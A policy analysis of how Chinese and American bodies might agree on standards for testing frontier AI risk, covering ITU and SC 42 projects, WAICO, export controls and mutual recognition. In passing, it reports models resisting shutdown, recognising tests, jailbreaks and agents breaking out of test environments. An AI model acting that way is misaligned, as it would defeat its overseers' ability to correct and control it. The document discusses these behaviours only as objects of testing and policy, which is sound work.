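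The companion Recommendation, approved in December 2025, adds security as a criterion but covers much more than frontier risk. CADE's *ITU publishes new standard for assessing AI foundation models* lists functionality, accuracy, interactivity and real-world usefulness among the Recommendation's other criteria. A third text, listed in AI Standards Hub's *ITU-T F.748.38 (06/2024)*, deals with requirements and evaluation methods for agents built on large models.

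In SC 42, the clearest Chinese example is a proposal for guidance on the risks of generative AI. The committee sent it to members for a vote in October 2024, with Qing An of Alibaba as the proposed project leader, according to ISO/IEC's *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* (2024). It planned a Technical Specification by January 2027. The committee was the formal proposer and its secretariat is at ANSI, so the project would be Chinese-led but American-administered.

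Beijing has stepped up preparation for such proposals. When TC260 set up WG9 in spring 2026, it also created a study group on international cybersecurity standards. SESEC reports that the group will compare domestic standards with foreign ones and help bring Chinese proposals to international bodies. A researcher at the industry ministry's China Electronics Standardization Institute chairs the group.

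### The dispute over facial recognition

In December 2019, the *Financial Times* reported that ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were among the companies proposing ITU standards for facial recognition and video monitoring. ITU standards often become policy in developing countries in Africa, the Middle East and Asia, and some of those countries were buying Chinese surveillance equipment. Critics feared that seemingly technical standards would settle privacy questions with few people involved to represent the public.

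The publicity does not seem to have brought many more American delegates to the ITU, since they made only one contribution to SG17 last June. Chinese companies continued to propose AI standards there. TAP is partly meant to catch texts with political consequences, but it works only if a government notices the problem and sends someone to object.

The precedent is less worrying for frontier risk than for surveillance, because a standard for testing whether a model can help make nerve gas would not help a government watch its citizens. But a standard could include Chinese content rules, like those in TC260's question banks, and spread them to the countries that adopted it.

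### What exists on frontier risk

The following projects are the most closely related to frontier safety commitments, but none of their published descriptions includes a threshold at which a developer must withhold a model.

| Project | Body and type of text | Who proposed it | Connection to frontier risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cyber capabilities of language models | ITU-T, technical report | TNO, a Dutch research organisation | Assesses a dangerous capability |
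| Controls on the behaviour of agentic systems | ITU-T, technical report | Not stated by the ITU | Misaligned behaviour |
| Security benchmark for foundation models | ITU-T, technical report agreed in June 2026 | Not stated by the ITU | Depends on what the benchmark tests |
| Security framework for autonomous agents | ITU-T, planned Recommendation | China Telecom, China Mobile and ZTE | Security of agents while they run |
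| Risks of generative AI | SC 42, proposed Technical Specification | SC 42, with a project leader from Alibaba | Names weapons knowledge and malware as risks |
| Testing of generative AI | SC 42, proposed standard | Singapore | Benchmarks and red-teaming |

TNO's project comes closest to a test for dangerous capabilities. TNO proposed it in May 2026 in ITU's *Proposed New Work Item XSTR.LLM-OCC "LLMs for offensive cyber capabilities"* (2026), and SG17 took it up the following month under a slightly different title. A report on how far models can help attackers would be useful to anyone setting a threshold, but a technical report cannot require anyone to run a test or act on the result.

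The project on agentic behaviour comes closest to addressing loss of control. ITU's *LS update of SG17 on Agentic AI* (2026) describes work on emergent and misaligned behaviour in advanced systems, and on controls to manage it. The project draws on developers' system cards, so some of what companies have disclosed about frontier models is already reaching the ITU. Its theoretical half uses ideas from the study of collective choice to combine conflicting objectives, so the result may be far from a practical shutdown test.

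This project is an exception among the 25 on agentic AI that the ITU counted in June. Many of the others deal with identity, permissions and trust between agents, and one is a report on OpenClaw's weaknesses. ITU's *Proposed new work item on X.aaia-sec* (2026) presents the Chinese proposal on autonomous agents, which will cover risks when an agent starts up and while it runs, and ways to observe it. This could help an operator stop an agent that misbehaves, but it would not determine whether a developer should release the model behind it.

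SG17 told SC 42 and two other standards groups about its new project on a security benchmark for foundation models in ITU's *LS/o on new work item of XSTR.AI-GSB* (2025), and agreed the report only six months later, in June. The English word "security" is ambiguous here, much like *anquan*. A security benchmark could include tests of hacking or weapons knowledge, but it could equally be limited to attacks on the model itself.

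The justification for the Alibaba-led proposal in SC 42 lists one of the main frontier risks, that generative AI could help people without specialist training to cause harm, with malware and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge as examples. It also lists hallucination, copyright and over-reliance on AI. The proposed guidance would identify the sources of such risks, assign responsibility for them and suggest controls. It could be useful without specifying when a model is too dangerous to release.

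Singapore's proposal, ISO/IEC 42119-8, could become the most practical route into international standards for a Chinese proposal. *Singapore proposes new AI testing standard* (w.media, 2026) reports that it would standardise how people test generative AI and that it grew out of testing tools Singapore already uses. It covers benchmarking and red-teaming (Indiplomacy, 2026). Developers could use the same methods to look for dangerous capabilities, and countries that disagree about thresholds could still agree on how to run and report a test. SC 42 discussed the proposal in April at a meeting in Singapore with experts from more than 35 countries, including China and the United States.

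An American project goes further than any of these, but it is not yet international. In June 2026, ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited people to help write a framework for managing frontier AI's distinctive risks, including cyber and biological threats. INCITS, an American standards developer, hosts the work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic and Google, supports it. If the drafters finish, the United States could offer the text to SC 42 as the basis for an international standard.

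### What ISO/IEC 42001 and 23894 leave to the company

SC 42 has published two standards on managing AI risk that a frontier developer can use. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and checks by which an organisation manages its use or development of AI. An outside body can certify that a company complies. ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on managing AI risk, and companies cannot be certified against it.

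| Question | ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO/IEC 23894 | Frontier safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which risks must the company consider? | Those relevant to its own situation and purposes | The same, with guidance on objectives and sources of risk | Named catastrophes, such as biological misuse |
| Who decides how much risk is acceptable? | The company | The company | The company, through thresholds set in advance |
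| Must it test for dangerous capabilities? | No specific test | No specific test | Yes |
| When must it hold a model back? | No set point | No set point | At a threshold, unless it can reduce the risk enough |
| Who checks? | Internal auditors, and a certifier if the company wants a certificate | Nobody in particular | Mainly the company, with some outside review |

The model in the earlier example can guide a novice through making a pathogen. Under ISO/IEC 42001, its developer has to assess the model's risks, choose how to treat them and keep records. A developer that has not set strict criteria for biological misuse could do all of this properly and still release the model. An auditor would check that the company had followed its process, but the standard contains no number or scenario that would require a different decision. A frontier safety framework is supposed to supply one.

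ISO/IEC 42001 is stronger than many frontier safety frameworks on internal audits. The standard requires them, while most of the companies that Stelling and colleagues studied scored zero in that area. A developer with both the standard and a framework that sets thresholds would have a reason to stop and someone inside the company responsible for checking that it did. Chinese companies often have safety teams and formal procedures but no published thresholds, so ISO/IEC 42001 would mostly certify the teams and procedures they already have.

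*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that both standards mainly address narrow AI, systems built for particular tasks. Risk management normally starts with a product's intended use. That works for a system that reads X-rays, but a general-purpose model has too many uses to list before release. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) makes a similar point about testing and calls frontier frameworks a new kind of instrument. The Forum's members have an interest in that view because they wrote many of the frameworks.

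A harder problem is reaching the agreement that a consensus standard requires. Ziosi and colleagues found that some difficulties come from poor implementation, but others come from a lack of scientific agreement or from conflicts between frontier practice and established risk management. Brian Tse of Concordia AI is a co-author, so this is not only a Western diagnosis. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) treats the choice of baseline, such as OpenAI's novice with the tools of 2021, as an open question that common industry practice might help to settle. Two laboratories could run the same experiment but disagree about whether the model had crossed a threshold because they chose different baselines.

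A committee could still start now by standardising how testers report which version of a model they examined, whether its safeguards were on, how many attempts they made and what baseline they used. A Chinese and an American laboratory could then compare results without adopting the same risk threshold. Setting a single threshold for acceptable biological risk would take much longer, and a bad one might be worse than none if companies treated it as permission to release any model below it.

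### The case for the ITU

The ITU's main advantage is its broad participation. Nearly every state is a member, and 410 people from 54 countries attended SG17's meeting in June. Ghana, Libya, Mali, Nigeria, Senegal, South Africa and Uganda were among the contributors. These countries may have to deal with the effects of open-weight models built elsewhere, and an ITU text could help a regulator with few AI specialists ask suppliers sensible questions.

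States also have powers that companies lack, such as sharing intelligence about attacks, changing procurement rules and ordering an operator to disconnect a dangerous service. A frontier-risk standard that depended on government action, such as reporting serious incidents across borders, would fit the ITU better than a standard on how to train a model.

SG17 is also responsible for a successful standard, X.509, which American companies use every day. It underlies the certificates that let a browser check whether it has reached the right website. X.509 is a joint text with ISO and IEC, and in July 2026 the organisations approved another in the same family, on moving to new cryptographic methods. A Chinese proposal could therefore begin in either ITU or ISO/IEC and become a common text if both agreed.

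### The case against it

X.509 succeeded because it dealt with networks and identity, which telecoms engineers understand. Measuring the risk that a model will deceive its testers takes different expertise, and SG17's programme offers little sign that people with that expertise are taking part. The ITU's mandate covers AI through telecommunications and digital technology, so a standard for training frontier models would stretch that mandate. SG17 has asked the IETF, the internet's main engineering body, to help identify overlaps in its work on agents.

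*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argues that government safety institutes could supply the missing expertise because they have technical staff, international contacts and public authority. Britain's institute fits that description well, but CnAISDA fits it poorly because it tests no models. China would therefore have to send people from Shanghai AI Laboratory or CAICT.

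A technical benchmark can become a Recommendation within a year. The 2025 text did so nine months after entering the work programme. But the projects on tool use and on language model data have target dates in early 2028, by which time today's tests may be obsolete. A contested text that needs the Traditional Approval Process (TAP) could take even longer or never pass.

American developers would probably ignore an ITU standard on frontier risk unless a customer or a foreign regulator required it. They are working through INCITS, and Washington's policy towards UN bodies gives them little reason to switch to the ITU. If Chinese, African and Gulf buyers used the ITU standard while American developers followed another, the two would be competing standards even if their tests were similar.

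### Which route suits a shared standard

| | ITU-T | SC 42 |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Telecommunications and digital technology, including security | AI in general |
| Expertise | Strong on networks, identity and security; thin on frontier testing | Broader on AI, but its main risk standards predate frontier practice |
| Speed | Under a year for some technical texts; into 2028 for current agent projects | A little over two years in the plan for the Alibaba-led guidance |
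| Who votes | Member states on contested texts | National standards bodies |
| Who can block | One state under TAP | More than a quarter of votes on a Draft International Standard |
| Use by American developers | Unlikely without outside pressure | More likely, especially if the American project feeds into it |

SC 42 is the better route for a standard that both Chinese and American developers would use. It focuses on AI, ANSI runs its secretariat, and Chinese experts already lead work there. The companies that would have to comply can influence the text through their national bodies. The EU also relies on standards to put its AI Act into practice, so developers have another reason to follow ISO and IEC's work, although an international standard does not automatically satisfy European law.

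ITU-T is the better route for a Chinese institution that wants a visible result soon, particularly on agents, and for one that cares more about reaching developing countries than about American adoption. It would make commercial sense for China Mobile or ZTE, which sell networks and equipment, but less sense for DeepSeek or Zhipu if they want to persuade a bank in London or a regulator in California that an open-weight model is safe.

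The order in which drafts arrive may matter as much as the choice of body. Committees tend to edit the draft they are given, so whoever brings a complete one gets to choose the headings. INCITS has only begun to recruit contributors, while Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI have had a full framework since July 2025. China could propose that framework to SC 42 as a Technical Specification before INCITS finishes its draft, but it is not among the Chinese proposals that have reached SC 42 and the ITU so far.

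## Political forces for rival or shared standards

Committee rules would allow a Chinese text on frontier risk to become an ISO/IEC standard. Whether other countries then used it would depend largely on relations between the United States and China. In 2026 the two governments agreed to talk about AI safety, but they also restricted each other's access to chips and models. China also founded an AI organisation that year, which no major Western democracy has joined. The two governments disagree more about who should set the rules than about which dangers to test for. Their first agreement on tests would most likely cover biological and chemical misuse.

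### Rival, parallel and shared standards

Two standards are rivals if a developer cannot meet both with the same model. They are parallel if their texts differ but their tests are similar. Countries share a standard if they use the same text or accept each other's test results (mutual recognition).

| Outcome | What a developer selling in both markets must do | Fact that would mark it |
|---|---|---|
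| Rival | Build two versions or give up one market | Meeting one country's requirement breaks the other's |
| Parallel | Run much the same tests twice and file two reports | Both sides test for the same dangers, but neither accepts the other's results |
| Shared | Test once | China and the United States adopt the same text, or a regulator accepts a foreign result without repeating the test |

Rival standards can result from rules on access to models as well as from disagreement about risk. If China required every developer to give its model's weights to a Chinese state laboratory before release, while American export controls banned sending those weights to China, an American developer could not obey both rules, however similar the two countries' tests were.

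Countries can also belong to competing organisations and still use the same tests.

### WAICO and its unclear role in standards

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is the most visible Chinese alternative to Western-led bodies. Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and promotes cooperation on AI and its governance. Vietnam, Iran, Togo and others signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Xinhua put the number of founding members at 38 in November, when China became the first country to ratify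 the agreement.

Accounts of WAICO's mandate on standards differ. Fudan University reports that in November 2025 Xi Jinping hoped WAICO would promote cooperation on development strategies, governance rules and technological standards. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists "harmonizing technical standards" first among WAICO's main functions. The RCC is a communications body of post-Soviet states, six of which had joined WAICO. But China's foreign ministry left standards out of its summary of the agreement, and its spokesman emphasised practical cooperation and training for developing countries when he described WAICO's next steps in November.

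"Harmonizing" could mean writing new standards or encouraging members to adopt existing ISO/IEC ones. In November, China was still working to get WAICO running, so the organisation is unlikely to publish a standard on frontier risk soon.

China could influence standards earlier through training. Graylin and colleagues report that Xi offered 5,000 AI training places over five years to people from developing countries. Regulators who learn model testing on these courses will probably use the same tests in their own countries.

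Graylin describes two readings of WAICO. In the first, China wants to set standards and make other countries dependent on it before the UN can agree on anything binding. In the second, WAICO's work on training, computing power and data fits well with a fund the UN has proposed. Graylin thinks the first reading is right about China's intentions and the second is right about what WAICO will do. According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the launch and called WAICO a "natural development" of China's 2023 governance initiative.

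In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on the Shanghai conference, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China sees WAICO as a way to get developing countries to build on Chinese AI. China's earlier attempts to found technology organisations have not been especially successful, but Schaefer considers this offer more attractive than most because many countries cannot afford the leading American models. Schaefer is waiting to see whether a broader range of countries joins.

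### American pressure and export controls

The White House may make it harder for countries to use both Chinese and American standards. In August 2026 it was drafting plans to require countries to pick a side in the AI competition and stay out of Beijing's framework, according to a Reuters report cited in Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026). If the plans became policy, a WAICO member such as Indonesia could be pressured to refuse Chinese test results even when the tests were sound. It would have less trouble using an ISO/IEC standard that Chinese experts helped write.

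Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump also rejected global AI regulation in November, while Xi called for cooperation on safety. An administration with this view is unlikely to accept UN authority over AI, which strengthens the case for taking a shared standard to SC 42 rather than the ITU.

The dispute over chips continues alongside the talks. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, lists AI chips and export controls among the matters the two leaders left unresolved in November. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that new American curbs on AI chips were already testing the improvement in relations.

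Controls on models affect standards more directly, because testers need access to the models. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes a US order that used export control law to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5, for fear that adversaries would jailbreak it. Under such an order, no Chinese laboratory can lawfully check an American developer's safety results.

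China has moved in the same direction. Graylin cites press reports from July that Beijing was considering tighter export controls on its most advanced models. By 29 October, Concordia AI was analysing new Chinese controls on AI exports, and it did not expect them to end the release of open weights. If Chinese developers kept their best models closed, foreign evaluators would need permission from the developer, and perhaps from Beijing, to test them.

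### Beijing's reply to the call for pacing

In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a worldwide "pacing of the frontier", which would slow the development of the most advanced models and require cooperation with China. He also argued for keeping democracies as far ahead of autocracies as possible and for continued controls on chips. Chinese officials could easily read the essay as a request that China slow down and stay behind.

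On 14 September, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* (Lim, 2026). Lim thinks Beijing wants an equal say in setting standards.

On the same day, TC260 published Governance Framework 3.0, which includes new material on loss of control. In The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026), Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI sees more common ground between Amodei and the Chinese government than people might assume. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia stresses that China will not accept a pause designed by American companies. These views are compatible, since China can reject Amodei's plan and still test for the dangers that worry him. This suggests that a standard on testing would be easier to agree on than one on how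 fast companies may develop new models.

### The US–China talks

The first official U.S.-China dialogue on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, achieved little. The American delegation brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* adds that China treated the talks as a way to stabilise the whole relationship, much like earlier climate talks. Later that year, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

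Trump and Xi revived discussion of AI in Beijing in May 2026, and China's foreign ministry announced that they had agreed to establish an intergovernmental AI dialogue. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called planned talks on "AI protocols" one of the visit's three most important achievements, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026). The Asia Society noted afterwards that Washington had issued no parallel statement.

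The leaders met again in Washington in September and agreed to set up an AI safety channel. The White House also announced that they would use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports. Earlier that month Trump had called fears of human extinction from AI a "hoax".

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November. According to Thorbecke, China's readout had one line on AI, which called for improving coordination, preventing security risks and keeping AI "always under human control". Trump told reporters that "joint guardrails" were needed but did not describe them. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how this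 would work.

The three meetings produced a dialogue, a channel and a military principle, but none of the public accounts mentions a test, a threshold or a standards body. The principle also has little to do with whether a company may release a model. Still, regular talks are more than the two countries had in 2025, and officials would need such talks to arrange recognition of each other's tests.

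The Wire China cites media reports that three AI topics were scheduled for a Trump–Xi summit: unexpected behaviour by AI systems, autonomous weapons, and misuse of open-source tools by non-state actors. Technical standards could cover unexpected behaviour and open-source misuse without either government revealing military plans.

China may have reasons to join AI safety talks that have little to do with safety. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a former American official recalls that Beijing was unreceptive at first, but changed its approach after realising that the world expected China and the United States to lead and that talking had little downside. Prestige may be enough reason to join a dialogue but not to adopt a standard, which imposes costs on a country's companies.

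### How mutual recognition could work

Zhou Bowen, the chair of TC260's AI safety group, has suggested mutual recognition, under which each country could keep its own laws and threshold.

The countries would first agree on how to run a test and report the result. A laboratory in each country would then test the same model, preferably one with open weights, and the two laboratories would compare results. If the results were close, regulators could agree to accept reports from both. Scientists could do everything except the last step without a treaty.

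Graylin heard a similar argument at a session on cooperation in Shanghai in July. The speakers wanted to connect the two legal systems without making them alike, using common terms for incidents, a common reporting format, shared tests and agreed levels of urgency. They cited the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which the American and Soviet navies reduced dangerous encounters while remaining adversaries. Several people Graylin met also supported an international standard for safety evaluation modelled on the work of the UN's nuclear agency. Trump's rejection of global regulation makes such a standard much less likely.

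Chinese institutions are already seeking recognition for more ordinary tests. In July, a Chinese standards institute, Huawei, Baidu and other organisations released an international version of their QiuSuo benchmark, partly to promote mutual recognition. SESEC's *International Forum on AI Standardization Convened at WAIC 2026 in Shanghai* (2026) lists computing power, language models, agents and robots among the benchmark's subjects. Mutual recognition could help companies sell abroad, but the benchmark is not a frontier-risk test.

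Finding suitable signatories for a testing agreement may be harder than designing the test, because technical expertise and regulatory authority tend to belong to different institutions. The Asia Society calls this an "expertise-authority gap". CAISI, the US government's testing centre, knows how to evaluate frontier models but cannot decide whether a company may release one. In June, officials reportedly told it to temporarily stop publishing its evaluations. Shanghai AI Laboratory has comparable expertise, but there is little public evidence that it can demand access to other companies' models before release. It also builds models, so it would be evaluating its competitors. The CAC can refuse to register a service but lacks the laboratory's technical depth.

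### Agreement among scientists, and a British proposal

Scientists from both countries already agree on much of what needs testing. The Singapore government brought together more than 100 participants from 13 countries in May 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann et al., 2026) sets out the resulting research agenda. Its contributors came from CAICT, Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance as well as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Zhou Bowen sat on the steering committee with the head of the Frontier Model Forum, the Western industry body.

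The document identifies "areas of mutual interest", in which competitors lose little by cooperating, and compares them to aviation safety, on which Boeing and Airbus share information. Carefully defined risk thresholds are one of these areas. The document also calls for agreed thresholds and secure facilities for outside testers across all the risks it covers, along with shared incident reporting and technical ways to prove that a company or country is keeping its commitments.

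This is the best evidence that Chinese and Western specialists could write a shared standard. But contributors took part as individuals and agreed on research, so they did not commit any company to using a threshold or any government to enforcing one. Contributors included staff from the British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes and the EU's AI Office, but none from CAISI.

On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

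The G20 includes China, the United States and several WAICO members, so the compact would not require countries to choose a side. The proposal for independent checks matters most for standards, because governments would have to decide whose checks to accept. But a G20 declaration would not contain test procedures, and Britain would still need Trump's agreement. If the text only repeated that humans must stay in control, it would add little to what Trump and Xi have already endorsed.

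### Is loss of control common ground?

Analysts disagree about whether China and the United States could base standards on loss of control, or only on misuse by criminals and terrorists. Graylin expects proposals about loss of control to make little progress in China and thinks cooperation against cyber, biological and chemical misuse is more likely to succeed. Graylin bases this view on conversations in Shanghai in July, in which safety mostly meant compliance.

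Paul Triolo, in the same collection as Graylin, saw a major change at the same conference. Xi's keynote explicitly mentioned loss of control, and Triolo calls his remarks on safety groundbreaking. A leading AI safety researcher joked to Triolo that the remarks "could have been written by me". Kristy Loke, another contributor, focuses on Xi's distinction between risks internal and external to AI systems. Loke thinks these overlap with what Western researchers call misalignment and misuse.

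Writing for DigiChina, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies identifies Xi's speech as his first known mention of loss of control specific to AI, but she finds it unclear whether Chinese leaders worry about AI pursuing the wrong goals. "Controllable" has long been a favourite word in Chinese AI policy, where it can also refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. An essay published in the Communist Party's leading theory journal the day before the speech seemed to define human control broadly, as the preservation of human judgement and power.

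Later evidence favours Triolo and Loke. Framework 3.0's examples of models resisting shutdown have little to do with political speech, and Zhipu's co-founder, Tang Jie, has called for international cooperation on self-improving AI, according to Thorbecke. Graylin could reply that statements are easy to make and that few Chinese companies have changed how they train models. That is fair for most companies, but regulators can write standards before companies want them, as the CAC's side is doing for agents.

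American policy raises similar doubts. The US president accepts the need for guardrails on superintelligence but calls extinction fears a hoax, so he may prefer to talk about terrorists. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment thinks neither government is prepared for a real loss-of-control incident.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations doubts that talks on any of these risks would achieve much. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he expects Beijing to negotiate in bad faith and recommends combining a narrow dialogue with maximum pressure through export controls. His objection is persuasive for promises about secret development, which outsiders cannot check, but less so for tests of open-weight models, because an American laboratory can rerun a Chinese test to check the result. Graylin similarly argues that an arrangement is worthwhile if it gives each side something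 new to verify, whatever the other's motives.

Loss of control is therefore a shared concern in a narrow sense. Both countries want an agent to stop when a person tells it to, and a standard could test that. They have not agreed on what to measure in a model that its developer might one day be unable to control, and Western developers have not agreed on this among themselves either.

### Where agreed tests look nearest

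| Risk | Political obstacle | State of the tests | Plausible first agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | High: each side suspects the other of hacking | Companies in both countries already use some of the same benchmarks | A common way to report results on public tests |
| Biological and chemical | Lower: neither side wants such weapons to spread | Expensive and hard to publish safely | A common method, with the dangerous details kept secret |
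| Loss of control | Mixed: the two sides may mean different things | Immature, and models can recognise tests | A shutdown test for agents |

Companies have made more progress than governments on shared cyber tests. Zhipu's and Anthropic's models, for example, already have scores on CyberGym. Governments will find it harder to agree. The Asia Society considers the subject especially sensitive because of Chinese operations against American infrastructure and long-standing complaints about stolen technology. An American executive order of June 2026 also set up a secret benchmark for deciding which models have dangerous cyber capabilities, so China cannot see the American threshold in order to adopt it. The likely result is parallel standards, with some shared public tests but separate official limits.

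The politics are easier for biological and chemical misuse. The Asia Society thinks weapons of mass destruction may be the most workable early subject for technical exchange, because neither government wants third parties to acquire the relevant skills. American nuclear laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks since April 2024, and the company is using the Frontier Model Forum to share methods for building safeguards. The testing takes place in a top secret setting, so participants in a similar arrangement for biology could share methods more easily than results.

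The Singapore Consensus recommends "uplift studies", which would suit this approach. Researchers give one group of novices a model and another group only ordinary tools, then compare how well they do on a harmless task that requires skills similar to those needed for a dangerous one. If 15 of 50 people succeed with the model and 5 of 50 without it, the model has raised the success rate by 20 percentage points. Chinese and American laboratories could agree on group sizes, time limits and the second group's tools, and keep the exact tasks secret. Each government could decide for itself whether a 20-point increase was too much. TC260 has no known project on biological misuse, so CAICT or Shanghai AI Laboratory would probably have to start the work.

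Tests for loss of control are further away. The Singapore Consensus still lists clear, usable red lines as a research priority, along with evaluations that work on models that can detect they are being tested. The exception is a test that gives an agent a reason and the means to resist shutdown. Chinese regulators will need such a test for their mandatory standard, and American companies whose agents have broken out of test environments also have good reason to use one.
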